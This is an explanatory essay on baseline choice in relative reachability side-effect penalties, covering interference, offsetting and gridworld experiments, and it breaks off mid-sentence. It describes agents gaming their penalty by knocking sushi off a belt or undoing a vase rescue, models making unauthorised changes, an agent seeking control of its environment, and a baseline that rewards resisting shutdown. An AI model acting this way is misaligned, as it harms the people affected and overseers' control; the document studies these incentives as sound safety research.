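# How the choice of baseline in relative reachability decides which actions are penalised

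## Side effects and the relative reachability penalty

Relative reachability measures how far an artificial agent has closed off possible states of its environment. A designer subtracts this amount from the agent's reward, which gives the agent a reason to do its task without causing damage along the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind described the measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. Any such measure has to compare the actual state of the world with another state, called the baseline, and much of the agent's behaviour depends on which baseline the designer picks.

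The penalty targets side effects, which Krakovna defines in the blog post *AI Safety* (2018) as disruptions of the environment that the agent's objective did not require. Suppose one agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as it can, and breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path. Another agent has to make an omelette, and breaks some eggs. Both actions are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the first agent could have avoided it by taking a slightly longer path, while the second could not have made an omelette without breaking eggs.

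A reward for moving a box across a room implicitly gives no value to anything else in the room, so an agent that maximises it may cause major damage for a tiny gain in speed. The designer can add a penalty for breaking a particular vase, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that the designer may not be able to anticipate every other kind of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, call writing out all the safety constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". One general penalty might work for many tasks, because side effects are similar even when the tasks are very different. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have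 often already arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

Explicit lists are useful in testing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with its own list of permitted changes. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The benchmark requires somebody to decide which changes are permitted for each kind of task, and a general penalty would spare the designer that work.

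### Putting a price on disruption

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. At each time step, the agent observes the state and takes an *action*, the world moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions given the state. Krakovna and colleagues assume that one of the available actions is the *noop*, or doing nothing, which has the same effect as the agent being off for that step.

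One way to build in a safety criterion is a hard constraint, for instance that the agent must never make its starting state impossible to get back to. That rules out the omelette, however much anyone wants one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a price. At every step the agent receives

total reward = task reward − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

where d, the *deviation measure*, turns the difference between the two states into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task.

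In a hypothetical example, the shortcut through the vase gives 1 point more reward than the detour, the omelette gives 50 points, and breaking either the vase or the eggs produces a deviation of 0.5 that is penalised once. With β at 10, the penalty is 5 points, so the agent walks round the vase and breaks the eggs, as it should. With β at 1, the penalty is half a point, so the agent breaks the vase as well. With β at 200, the penalty is 100 points, so the agent breaks neither and makes no omelette. The formula contains no test of whether an effect was necessary. The agent treats the eggs and the vase differently only because the rewards at stake differ, so it will still cause a side effect when the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

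Krakovna and colleagues introduced the separation of the penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write the penalty in the same form in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and treat the baseline, the deviation measure and the scale β as separate design decisions. The separation matters because either part can create a bad incentive, and fixing one may leave the other's faults in place. The baseline might be the state in which the agent started, the state that would hold had the agent never acted, or the state that would hold had it skipped only its last action. Seeing what each baseline does first requires a deviation measure.

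### Reachability

Let x and y be two states. The reachability of y from x, written R(x; y), is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the agent could get from x to y if getting there were all it cared about. In symbols,

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to arrive at y from x, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. A state is always fully reachable from itself, so R(y; y) = 1. If the agent can never get to y, N is infinite and, for γ below 1, R is 0. In between, distance counts: with γ at 0.99, a state ten certain steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

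Setting γ to 1 gives *undiscounted* reachability, which is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching y. In a deterministic environment, this is 1 if y can be reached and 0 if it can't. With undiscounted reachability, the agent is penalised only for making a state permanently unreachable or less likely to be reached, while discounted reachability also penalises delay. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a vase that the agent breaks but could mend. The states with an intact vase are still reachable, but they take longer to reach than if the agent had gone round the vase, and a discounted measure penalises that delay.

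### Why plain unreachability fails

The obvious deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

unreachability = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

Any irreversible act takes R to 0 and the penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make the same criticism of rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state, since breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire are then treated as equally bad. The problem is worst for tasks like the omelette, where some irreversible act is unavoidable. After the agent breaks the first egg, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid further damage, which Krakovna calls a "what the hell effect".

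The Box environment, from the test suite of Leike and colleagues, tests this in a small grid where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it cannot be moved again. The agent can also take a slightly longer path, pushing the box to the right, where it can still be pushed back. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move, so without a penalty it takes the short path.

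An unreachability penalty does not stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Even the careful path loses the original arrangement, because an agent that pushes the box right and then back again ends up on the other side of it. Both paths therefore incur the full penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. On a scale where 1 is the safe path and 0 is the box in the corner, Krakovna and colleagues found that unreachability scored 0 with every baseline they tried, while relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline. They had tuned β separately for each penalty, keeping whichever of eight values between 0.1 and 300 gave the best behaviour by a measure hidden from the agent. Unreachability's failure is more convincing because none of these values prevented it. The tuning also makes relative reachability look slightly better than it would in practice, where a designer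 would have no hidden measure to tune against. Krakovna grants on AXRP that one could call the agent ending up on the wrong side of the box a quirk of the grid, but thinks the case reflects a real feature of irreversibility, which is that it comes in degrees.

### Counting every state

Relative reachability captures those degrees by looking at all states and not just at the baseline. For each state s it asks how much less reachable s is from the actual state than it would have been from the baseline state, and then it takes the average:

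RR(actual; baseline) = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The path that pushes the box into the corner gets a larger penalty because the agent can no longer reach any arrangement with the box elsewhere. Pushing the box to the right makes far fewer arrangements unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases, either of which the agent can break. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four states from the untouched room, but only two after breaking one vase. With the untouched room as baseline and no discounting, the relative reachability penalty is therefore 2/4, or 0.5, for breaking one vase and 3/4 for breaking both. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in either case.

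In a room with many vases, each broken one halves the number of states still within reach, so breaking k of them incurs a penalty of 1 − 1/2^k. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and the tenth about 0.001. Breaking a hundred gives a penalty just under 1, roughly twice the penalty for breaking one. The penalty therefore rises with the number of broken vases, but far less than proportionally, and an agent that has broken nine has very little reason to avoid breaking the tenth. This happens because all states are weighted equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a designer could give each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. A suitable choice of weights would make the penalty proportional to the number of broken vases.

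Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that an agent should keep states reachable even if nobody has asked for them, because people will later want other things done in the same environment and nobody knows yet what. If tomorrow's task is to put flowers in a vase, an agent that breaks the vase today can't do it. Their method treats every state as equally likely to be the goal of a future task and rewards the agent for staying able to reach it, but only to the extent that it would have been reachable by default. In a deterministic environment, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Weighting all states equally assumes complete ignorance about future tasks, which is convenient but surely false. Krakovna accepted in the AXRP interview that a measure with no information about human preferences probably cannot be useful. The example was an agent knocking a bucket of water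 into a swimming pool, which matters only if there was something special about the water.

Calculating the penalty exactly requires the reachability between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. For larger problems, they propose using a smaller set of representative states.

### Losses, gains and attainable utility

The "max(…, 0)" in the formula means that the penalty counts only losses of reachability. If the agent's actions make a state easier to reach than it would have been from the baseline, the difference is negative and counts as zero in the average. This is the *truncated difference*. The *absolute difference* instead drops the minus sign and penalises gains at the same rate as losses. Both rules work with each baseline and deviation measure, and relative reachability uses truncation by default.

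Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) define a related measure, *attainable utility*, in *Conservative Agency*. It compares how well the agent could do on each of a set of auxiliary reward functions from the actual state and from the baseline state, then adds up the absolute differences. It reduces to relative reachability if there is one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and only losses count.

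Turner and colleagues use the absolute difference, which penalises an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, with shutdown in mind. An agent that avoids being shut down can achieve more than one that has been switched off, and a rule that counted only losses would not penalise this. Krakovna and colleagues note that the absolute difference also discourages changes people want.

### A world with a vase and a door

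A small world is enough to compare baselines. It contains a vase, which is either intact or broken, and a door, which is either open or closed. A broken vase cannot be mended, but the agent can open and close the door at will. The state does not include the agent's position, so there are four possible states.

While the vase is intact the agent can reach all four. Once the vase is broken it can reach only two, broken with the door open and broken with the door closed. Without discounting, the position of the door makes no difference to any of this, and the penalty depends only on the vase:

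| Vase in the baseline state | Vase in the actual state | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 0 | 0 |
| intact | broken | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| broken | broken | 0 | 0 |
| broken | intact | 0 | 0.5 |

Discounting changes the penalties only slightly. If each change takes one step and γ is 0.99, the penalty for breaking the vase is just under 0.5. Opening a door that is closed in the baseline carries a penalty of about 0.005, because closing it again would take a step.

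The penalty is 0.5 when the vase is broken in the actual state and intact in the baseline state, whether it was broken by the agent, the wind, or a second agent that the first one built. If the vase is also broken in the baseline state, the penalty is zero, even if the agent smashed it on purpose.

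## Three baselines and the events each one charges to the agent

Whether the vase is broken in the baseline state depends on how the designer defines that state. The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would hold now if the agent had acted as it did until its last action, and done nothing instead of that one. According to Krakovna on AXRP, the idea of comparing the world with one in which the agent does nothing goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise version.

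### Where the comparison world branches off

Suppose the agent starts in state s₀, and its action at step t takes the world from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ. Let I(s) be the state that follows s when the agent takes the noop and everything else in the world, including the wind and other people, carries on as usual.

| Baseline | Where the comparison world branches off | Baseline state at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | never | s₀ |
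| Inaction | at the first step | I applied t times, starting from s₀ |
| Stepwise inaction | at the last step | I(sₜ₋₁) |

The starting-state baseline is a snapshot, with no second course of events. The inaction baseline is a second course of events in which the agent is idle. It branches off at the first step and runs alongside the actual one for the whole episode. The stepwise baseline starts a new branch at every step, and each branch lasts only for that step. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives much the same formulas but calls the stepwise version the "future inaction baseline".

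If the environment changes only when the agent acts, the inaction baseline is always the starting state, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is true of the Box environment. The inaction and stepwise baselines agree up to and including the agent's first action other than a noop, because until then both comparisons start from the same state. All three baselines differ only if the environment changes on its own and the agent has already taken an action other than a noop.

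The baselines also differ in what the agent has to know. For the starting-state baseline, it only has to remember the starting state. The other two need a prediction, because nobody observes the world in which the agent did nothing. The stepwise baseline needs a prediction of one step from the state the agent has just left, while the inaction baseline needs one covering the whole episode so far, so the agent has to know how many steps have passed. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020), Krakovna describes this as a disadvantage of the inaction baseline, because standard reinforcement learning methods are easier to apply when the penalty depends only on the latest states.

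In the relative reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what a noop would do. In their 2020 work on future tasks, they had the agent learn this from its own noops and assume that a noop would change nothing in states where it had never tried one. This worked about as well as exact prediction in their gridworlds. Gridworlds are small enough for an agent to try the noop nearly everywhere, so the result may not carry over to larger settings.

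The branch point determines which events are penalised. The penalty counts an event against the agent only if it happened in the actual world but not in the comparison world. Events before the branch point are in the history of both worlds, so they add no penalty. Neither do later events that would have happened without the agent. On AXRP, Krakovna says that any difference from the do-nothing world counts as caused by the agent. The agent need not have intended the event, foreseen it or been near it.

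This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the event must also change what the agent can reach. Without discounting, opening the door therefore incurs no penalty. Preventing something also counts as an event. If somebody was about to replace a broken vase and the agent locked them out, the comparison world contains an intact vase and the actual world does not, so the agent is penalised. The absolute difference also penalises the agent for preventing a loss that occurs in the comparison world.

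The starting-state baseline is a fixed snapshot that leaves out every later event, so it penalises the agent for any loss of reachability, even one the agent didn't cause. Turner and colleagues give the moving hands of a clock as an example of ordinary change that this baseline can penalise.

The rule also gives a slightly odd result when the agent causes something that was about to happen anyway. Suppose the wind is due to break the vase at step 3, and the agent breaks it at step 2. With the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 at step 2 and none afterwards, because from step 3 on the vase is broken in the comparison world too. With the starting-state baseline, it would receive a penalty of 0.5 at step 2 and at every later step.

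Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the environment is worth preserving. Using the starting state assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived. Using the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way at the start would put it in good order. Using the stepwise baseline assumes that those processes, such as people's behaviour, keep adjusting to what the agent does. Suppose the agent opens the door, and a person sees this and comes in to tidy the room. The tidying is missing from a comparison world that branched off before the door opened, so under the inaction baseline it counts as the agent's effect. The next stepwise comparison begins with the door already open, so the person tidies the room in the comparison world too, and the tidying cancels out.

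### What an idle agent pays

A simple test for any baseline is to let the agent take the noop and see whether it still incurs a penalty. In a deterministic world the stepwise baseline always passes. If the agent takes the noop at step t, the actual state is

sₜ = I(sₜ₋₁)

and this is also the definition of the baseline state. The two are identical, so exactly the same states are reachable from both, every difference in the average is zero, and so is the penalty. Nothing in this argument depends on what else happens during the step. The vase may break, or the house may burn down, and it will do so in both worlds. Nor does it matter how the world came to be in state sₜ₋₁, even if the agent itself had left the vase on the edge of a shelf. Turner and colleagues list the zero penalty for not acting among the reasons for using this baseline.

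The inaction baseline guarantees a zero penalty for doing nothing only if the agent has taken the noop at every step so far. The actual state is then I applied t times to s₀, which is the baseline state by definition. After any other action, the two states may differ, and they may stay different however long the agent then does nothing. The penalty can still be zero, for instance if the agent opened the door and closed it again.

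The starting-state baseline fails even for an agent that has been idle throughout, since the wind can break the vase without any help.

In a deterministic world, doing nothing from the start incurs no penalty under either of the inaction baselines. The penalty can't go below zero, so an agent with no task reward to gain can't do better than that. Krakovna and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their future-task reward in 2020, using the inaction baseline. With the starting-state baseline, an agent may be able to lower its penalty by *interference*, which means preventing changes that it did not cause.

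In a world with chance, an agent can be penalised even when it does nothing. Suppose that the wind breaks the vase with probability one half while the agent is idle, and that the baseline state comes from a separate draw of the same wind. One time in four, the vase will be broken in the actual state and intact in the baseline state. The idle agent is then penalised 0.5, or 0.125 on average, for damage it did not cause. The attainable utility penalty of Turner and colleagues avoids this by comparing the expected value of acting with the expected value of the noop for each auxiliary reward. If the action is itself the noop, the difference is zero, whatever the wind then does. So a stepwise penalty can give an idle agent zero penalty in a world with chance, depending on how the designer writes the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues restricted their proof to deterministic worlds and left the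 general case to later work.

In the comments on Vika's post, Adam Shimi suggested using the state just before each action as the baseline. Like the starting-state baseline, this is a snapshot, but it is updated at every step. It fails because it would penalise an idle agent once for any vase that the wind breaks. Turner had also found the idea attractive, but he raised a more serious objection. Just before a shutdown, the agent is running and could avoid being switched off. Letting the shutdown happen counts as an enormous loss compared with that state, so the penalty gives the agent a strong reason to resist.

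### Three things that can happen to the vase

The vase-and-door world illustrates these differences numerically. Its four states leave out the weather and the vase's location, so without discounting, the penalty still depends only on whether the vase is broken. The vase starts intact in every case.

In case (a), the agent is idle from the beginning, and the wind breaks the vase at step 3. In case (b), there is no wind, and the agent breaks the vase at step 3. In case (c), the agent moves the vase out of the draught at step 2; otherwise the wind would have broken it at step 3.

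| Case | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) wind breaks the vase | 0.5 at every step from step 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) agent breaks the vase | 0.5 at every step from step 3 | 0.5 at every step from step 3 | 0.5 once, at step 3 |
| (c) agent saves the vase, truncated difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) agent saves the vase, absolute difference | 0 | 0.5 at every step from step 3 | 0 |

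For cases (a) and (b) the truncated and absolute differences give the same figures.

The starting-state baseline penalises the agent equally in (a) and (b). The inaction baseline penalises it only in (b), because the gust in (a) would have broken the vase even if the agent had done nothing, whereas the vase in (b) would have survived.

The stepwise baseline also penalises (b), but only once. At step 3 the comparison world starts from a room with an intact vase, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.5. At step 4 the comparison world starts from a room where the vase is already broken, so the two worlds match again. Turner and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an agent should not be penalised repeatedly for a single action.

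The choice of baseline also changes the size of the total penalty. In an episode of 20 steps, breaking the vase at step 3 incurs 18 penalties of 0.5 with the starting-state or inaction baseline, for a total of 9, but a total of only 0.5 with the stepwise baseline. With β at 10, these totals reduce the reward by 90 and 5 points respectively. A value of β that works well with one baseline may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

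Because the starting-state and inaction baselines penalise the same damage repeatedly, they also penalise late damage much less than early damage. An agent that waits until step 20 to break the vase receives a penalty of 0.5 with every baseline. The difference seems hard to defend, since the vase is just as broken when the episode ends. The method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 removes most of this distortion by weighting each step by the chance that the current task ends there. These weights add up to 1 over an episode, so an irreversible loss at the outset counts once in total, however long the episode lasts.

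The method of counting matters only in case (c). From step 3 on, the vase is intact in the actual world and broken in the inaction baseline. The truncated difference ignores the gain in reachability and gives a penalty of 0, while the absolute difference gives 0.5 at every step for as long as the vase survives. The absolute difference therefore penalises an agent that has saved a vase as much as one that has smashed it. With the starting-state baseline, both methods give 0 because the vase was intact at the start and still is.

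With discounting, the truncated difference no longer gives a penalty of exactly zero. With γ again at 0.99, the states with a broken vase are slightly further away for an agent whose vase is whole, because it would have to break the vase first. The resulting penalty is only about 0.005 per step, but an agent that has already collected its reward may have no further reward to outweigh it. The agent may then do better by *offsetting*, which means undoing its own effects to get back to the baseline.

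The stepwise baseline gives zero penalty in case (c) because it compares the two states at a single moment. At step 2 the vase is intact whether or not the agent moves it. At step 3 the comparison world starts with the vase already out of the draught, so the gust misses it there too. A designer can add *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen from each state if the agent did nothing further. With the absolute difference, the penalty would then be about 0.5, applied once at step 2, because the vase breaks in one prediction but not the other.

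### What counts as doing nothing

All of this assumes we know what it would mean for the agent to do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein take it to mean that the agent was never successfully switched on. Their baseline is a probability distribution over the worlds in which the attempt to switch it on failed. This distribution only makes sense if failure is possible, so they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The exact probability does not matter, because the comparison conditions on the interruption having occurred.

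Krakovna and colleagues instead use a policy of noops, in which the agent is present but does nothing at every step. Lindner and colleagues note that the two definitions differ slightly, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. Suppose a person trips over an idle robot and falls against the vase. The robot is also there in the noop baseline, so the vase breaks in both worlds and the agent is not penalised. If the baseline is a world where nobody deployed the robot, the vase survives there, and the agent is penalised for the broken vase.

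Armstrong and Levinstein were aware of this and suggest hiding the agent in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running. Any visible impact then comes from its decisions and not from its existence. They also admit that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably notice and try again, so the comparison world would soon contain an active agent. A noop policy faces a similar problem in any realistic setting, because the owners of a robot that never moves will eventually call for a repair.

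In a gridworld, the noop is a clearly defined action available to the agent. Krakovna says on AXRP that doing nothing is less well defined in the real world, and counts this among the obstacles to using such a penalty there. Naiff and Goel suggest treating an empty string as the noop for a system that produces text. Krakovna and colleagues point out that switching an agent off is hard to express as a policy when the environment has no noop, and they assume that the designer has provided a baseline policy.

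Doing nothing can also have drastic effects. If the agent is driving a car along a winding road, a noop at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the stepwise baseline would then not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Under the branching rule, the agent is penalised only for events that don't also happen in the comparison world, and the crash there spills the coffee too. They suggest replacing the noop with something like following the road, but concede that such a substitute is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline can have the same problem, for instance when an agent takes over from a human driver and the car is already moving in the starting state.

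*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the actions of AI agents, gets round the problem by stipulating the baseline. It tests whether an action, compared with a null action, changes the probabilities of what happens next to listed parts of the outside world, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. The contract specifies the null action for every situation in advance, and the operator may not change it after seeing the price. Otherwise the operator could pick whichever default made the agent's behaviour look least consequential. The null action can be a default like following the road, but the parties still have to think of a sensible one for each situation, which is some of the work that a general penalty was supposed to save.

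### Default and ideal

The car example suggests that the baseline should be good, or at least safe. Shimi raised a version of this point with Krakovna in the comments on her post. The baseline sometimes describes what should happen and sometimes what clearly should not, such as a car running over a pedestrian. Shimi asked whether the measure should therefore evaluate the baseline itself and encourage the agent to depart from a bad one.

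Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to represent "what happens by default", not what should happen. It filters out effects that the agent did not cause, so that the agent is not penalised for them. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid. Shimi answered that killing someone by doing nothing still feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna thought that part of this intuition came from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and compared the idle agent to one that nobody had deployed. On this view, if a person dies while the agent sits in its box, the death is not part of the agent's impact on the world.

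That comparison is convincing for the inaction baseline, which describes a world without the agent's actions. It fits the stepwise baseline less well, because the default at each step includes whatever the agent has already set in motion. If the agent has accelerated a car towards a pedestrian, the car will hit the pedestrian by default, even though the agent would not have been driving if nobody had deployed it.

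Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the system itself, rather than a neutral default. They call the design of such policies for continuous control an open problem. The disagreement is partly about what a baseline is for. If it only has to separate the agent's effects from everybody else's, a default with bad outcomes is acceptable, since an idle agent is not to blame for the wind. But the spilled coffee is the agent's own doing, and a disastrous default hides it. So even on Krakovna's understanding of its purpose, a baseline can be too bad to serve that purpose. In the same comment thread, Turner suggested a compromise in which a "dumber" policy, trained to capture what normally happens, replaces the noop. Someone would then have to decide what the simple policy should learn, which would bring back some of the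 human judgement that Krakovna wanted to avoid.

In other work the baseline does serve as a standard of performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a *baseline value* as the value, by the designer's preferences, of what can be expected to happen if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this is detrimental. The paper contrasts this with the literature on side effects, where the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour. In case (c), if the designer would rather have the vase whole, an agent that saves it performs better than the baseline value, but with the inaction baseline and the absolute difference it is penalised 0.5 at every step for having made a difference.

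## Interference and offsetting under the starting-state and inaction baselines

The penalty depends only on how the actual state differs from the baseline state. An agent that maximises its total reward will reduce this difference in whatever way gives up the least reward. The designer hopes it will do so by causing less damage, but it may also be able to do so by controlling other people or undoing its own useful work.

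If the wind breaks the vase at step 3 of a 20-step episode, an idle agent loses 90 points under the starting-state baseline when β is 10. An agent that moves the vase out of the draught avoids the whole penalty. This seems helpful, but the baseline also penalises the agent for changes that people make on purpose. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a person eating a sandwich. Once the sandwich is gone, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, so it has a reason to take the sandwich away first. In a note to the interview, Krakovna warned that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

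### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in the Sushi environment, a gridworld restaurant with a conveyor belt. Each time the agent acts, the belt moves a dish of sushi one square closer to a person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent can reach it without touching the dish, or it can take an equally long route through the dish's square and knock the dish off the belt. The task has nothing to do with the sushi, so the agent should leave the dish alone.

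The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and corrects them by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers ran every penalty with 20 random seeds, gave the agents a perfect model of the noop, and tuned β by searching the same eight values as in the Box environment. A score of 1 again means the desired behaviour, and 0 means the agent took the sushi off the belt.

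Relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines. The starting state contains an uneaten dish of sushi, so when the person eats it, the agent loses access to many states that it could have reached at the start. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, the dish survives and many of those states stay reachable. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so those states are also unreachable there, and the agent does not lower its penalty by saving the dish.

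An agent with no penalty scored only 0.8. Its reward gave it no reason to prefer either route, so it presumably knocked the dish off sometimes by chance. A very small penalty is therefore enough to determine the route, and the score of 0 does not show how much an agent would sacrifice in order to interfere. A 2020 version of the test by Krakovna and colleagues is better in this respect because the interfering route is longer. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible, with no baseline, still took the longer route and interfered once per episode, but it stopped when the researchers added the inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the future-task reward, adding the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.05 interferences per episode.

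Plain unreachability did not cause interference in either version, even when the agent compared the present with its starting state. The dish starts at the beginning of the belt and the agent can never put it back there, so the starting state is unreachable whether or not the agent saves the dish. The penalty is 1 at every step on either route, and saving the dish does not reduce it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work for DeepMind's safety blog, says that unreachability passes "arguably, for the wrong reason". If the agent could return the dish to its original place, unreachability would probably encourage interference too.

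### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

The inaction baseline causes problems when the task is to change what would otherwise have happened. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things people threw out by mistake. It rescues a vase and collects the reward. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be gone, so the rescued vase is a deviation from the baseline. The robot can then end the deviation by throwing the vase away.

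The Vase environment reproduces this on another conveyor belt. A vase travels towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty almost always rescues the vase and leaves it alone, for a score of 0.98. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Krakovna co-founded, the conveyor-belt tests were designed so that an agent without a penalty behaves correctly and any bad behaviour must come from the penalty.

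With the inaction baseline, the result depended on discounting and on whether the penalty counted gains. The middle column below gives the penalty for a rescued vase in the small vase-and-door world, with γ = 0.99 for the discounted versions. The last column gives the behaviour Krakovna and colleagues found in the Vase environment.

| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Penalty per step for a rescued vase | Behaviour after the rescue |
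|---|---|---|
| undiscounted, truncated | 0 | leaves the vase off the belt |
| undiscounted, absolute | 0.5 | puts the vase back |
| discounted, truncated | about 0.005 | puts the vase back |
| discounted, absolute | about 0.5 | puts the vase back |

Under the undiscounted truncated version, the agent has no penalty to offset, because the rescue only adds to the states the agent can reach, and truncation ignores gains. The absolute difference counts those gains, so it penalises the agent for the rescue at every step until the vase breaks.

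Discounting brings offsetting back even with truncation. States with a broken vase take slightly longer to reach from the current state than from the baseline state, and a discounted measure counts that extra time as a loss of reachability, which truncation does not remove.

Even a penalty of 0.005 per step makes the agent put the vase back, because by this time it has already collected its 50 points, has no other reward to gain, and loses nothing by moving. Any penalty above zero would have the same effect, so no value of β in the search worked, and discounted relative reachability scored 0 even at its best setting. A lower β reduces the penalty without removing it, and with a high enough β the agent would not rescue the vase in the first place.

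The results for the other measures mostly fit this explanation. Unreachability also led to offsetting with discounting but not without it. The exception was discounted attainable utility with truncation, which avoided offsetting some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues say this is probably because the learning process had not converged.

No agent with the stepwise baseline put the vase back. Once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts from that state, so leaving it off adds no penalty. These agents also used inaction rollouts, which predict that a vase on the belt will break, so putting it back would have added a new penalty.

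The starting-state baseline also did well, but only because the task happened to suit it. The vase was intact at the start, so the penalty encourages the agent to keep it intact, just as it encouraged the agent to save the sushi. In both environments, an object that reaches the end of the belt is lost for good. People want the sushi eaten and the vase saved, but the penalty doesn't represent that difference.

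### How far the gridworld results carry

These experiments are mainly useful as counterexamples. One clear case of offsetting shows that discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline is not safe in general. As in the Box environment, the failures are more informative than the successes because the researchers tuned β in each penalty's favour.

Running the experiments was worthwhile even though most of the results could have been predicted from the formulas. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Krakovna that he had once worked out by hand what relative reachability would do in his own example and got it wrong. The experiments also showed that unreachability passes the Sushi test by accident. Turner and colleagues got consistent results from their own versions, in which agents plan nine steps ahead. Attainable utility with the starting-state baseline failed a test in which the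 agent should not block a pallet on its way to a person. Attainable utility with the inaction baseline failed a vase-rescue test, and so did discounted relative reachability.

The gridworlds can't show how often such behaviour would occur in a realistic setting, where moving uses resources and the agent usually has other work to do. A penalty of 0.005 per step might then have no effect. The gridworlds also can't show that a penalty that passes their tests is free of bad incentives, because each environment tests for one incentive that somebody had already thought of. Krakovna said in 2021 that even basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a robot crossing a room with vases in it, were still missing.

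*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves the choice of the penalty's weight. It uses an attainable utility penalty and adjusts the weight while the agent runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting the weight would not fix the inaction baseline in the Vase environment, where no weight gives the right behaviour. The paper's method avoids this problem by comparing each action with a baseline action taken from the same state, as the stepwise baseline does.

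### A formal definition of interference

For some time Krakovna could explain interference only by pointing to the Sushi environment. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave a definition, based on the idea that an agent with no task should do nothing. Let π′ be the baseline policy, for example a noop at every step. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward, which can be a side-effect penalty with a minus sign. Let W_π(s₀) be the expected discounted total of this reward when the agent follows policy π from the starting state. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy π does better than the baseline policy:

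W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

In the wind example, ignoring the discount, the idle agent's total is −90 under the starting-state baseline. An agent that moves the vase gets a total of 0, so this baseline creates an interference incentive. Under the inaction baseline, the idle agent's total is already 0, and no policy can do better.

A reward for keeping future tasks possible also creates this incentive if it has no baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a world of two states, which we can think of as "sushi present" and "sushi eaten". The default action leads from the first to the second, and there is no way back. The agent can also take an action that keeps the sushi where it is. Let F(present) and F(eaten) be the probabilities that a future task will require each state. Keeping the sushi is better than the default whenever

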